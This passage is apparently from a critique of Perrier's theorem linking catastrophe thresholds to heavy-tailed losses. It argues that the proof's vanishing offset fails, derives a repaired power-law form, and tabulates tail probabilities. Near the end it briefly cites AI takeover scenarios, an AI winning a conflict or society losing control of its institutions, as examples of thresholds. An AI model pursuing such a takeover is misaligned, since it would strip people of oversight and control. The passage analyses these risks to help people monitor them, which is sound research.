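where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as y grows. The chance of a very large loss would then be almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold.

But the offset cannot shrink in this way. A loss above 1,000 is also a loss above 100, so the left-hand side cannot rise as y grows, but a shrinking offset makes the right-hand side rise whenever α has some chance of falling in the gap. The two sides can match only if the offset is zero, which would mean every crossing causes an unlimited loss.

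Perrier gets the vanishing offset by assuming that the new state moves off to infinity as α falls to the threshold. But in Perrier's formula for the fold, the paper's main example, the distance to the new state is proportional to √(α − α_c), so it is smallest at the threshold. If the loss is the square of that distance, a loss above y requires α to exceed the threshold by an amount proportional to y. The proof therefore derives an offset that grows without limit as the loss increases, although it relies on one that vanishes.

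With a growing offset, any heavy tail in the losses has to come from α itself. In the squared example, the loss is proportional to how far α lands past the threshold. If α follows a bell curve, very large losses are as rare as very large values of α, and the tail is thin. A heavy-tailed α would give heavy-tailed losses even without a threshold.

In a collapse like the murky lake's, the system moves to a distant state, so the square root does not describe it either. Even the smallest crossing of the threshold causes a large loss, and going further past it adds little. A record of many such collapses would show a cluster of large events of similar size, much like dragon-kings, with nothing between them and the ordinary fluctuations.

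The theorem can be repaired by keeping the assumption that losses are unlimited at the threshold and following it through. Suppose the loss is

Y = C(α − α_c)^(−s),

where C and s are positive constants. Losses are now largest just past the threshold, so Y exceeds y only if α lands within a distance of (C/y)^(1/s) beyond it. If α is about equally likely to land anywhere in that narrow band, with probability density q, then

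P(Y > y) ≈ q × (C/y)^(1/s).

This is a power law with a tail exponent of 1/s. With q and C both equal to 1, the chances are as follows.

| s | Tail exponent | Chance of a loss above 100 | Chance of a loss above 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 10% | 1% |

When s = 1, losses have a power-law tail for the same reason that the reciprocal of a quantity near zero does. Small losses in such a system would be informative about large ones, even though a threshold produces them, because one formula covers losses of every size. A few hundred moderate losses would be enough to estimate the exponent.

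The formula requires losses to be worst just past the threshold and milder far beyond it, and it is hard to find a catastrophe that behaves this way. Some quantities do peak at a threshold, such as the average size of the cascades that stop by themselves. But an AI system with a 99% chance of winning a conflict should not do less damage than one with a 91% chance, and a society that has lost nearly all its influence over its institutions is not better off than one that has just begun to lose it. The repaired theorem is mathematically sound, but it probably applies to none of the thresholds that people have proposed for AI.

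Perrier's advice to monitor the control parameter and keep it away from the threshold does not depend on the theorem. If large losses occur only past the threshold, the chance of a large loss cannot exceed the chance of crossing it, whatever the distribution of losses. Grid operators can use this bound because they can calculate roughly how much generation they can lose before the voltage becomes unstable. To use it for AI, people would first have to agree on what to measure and then locate the threshold without crossing it.
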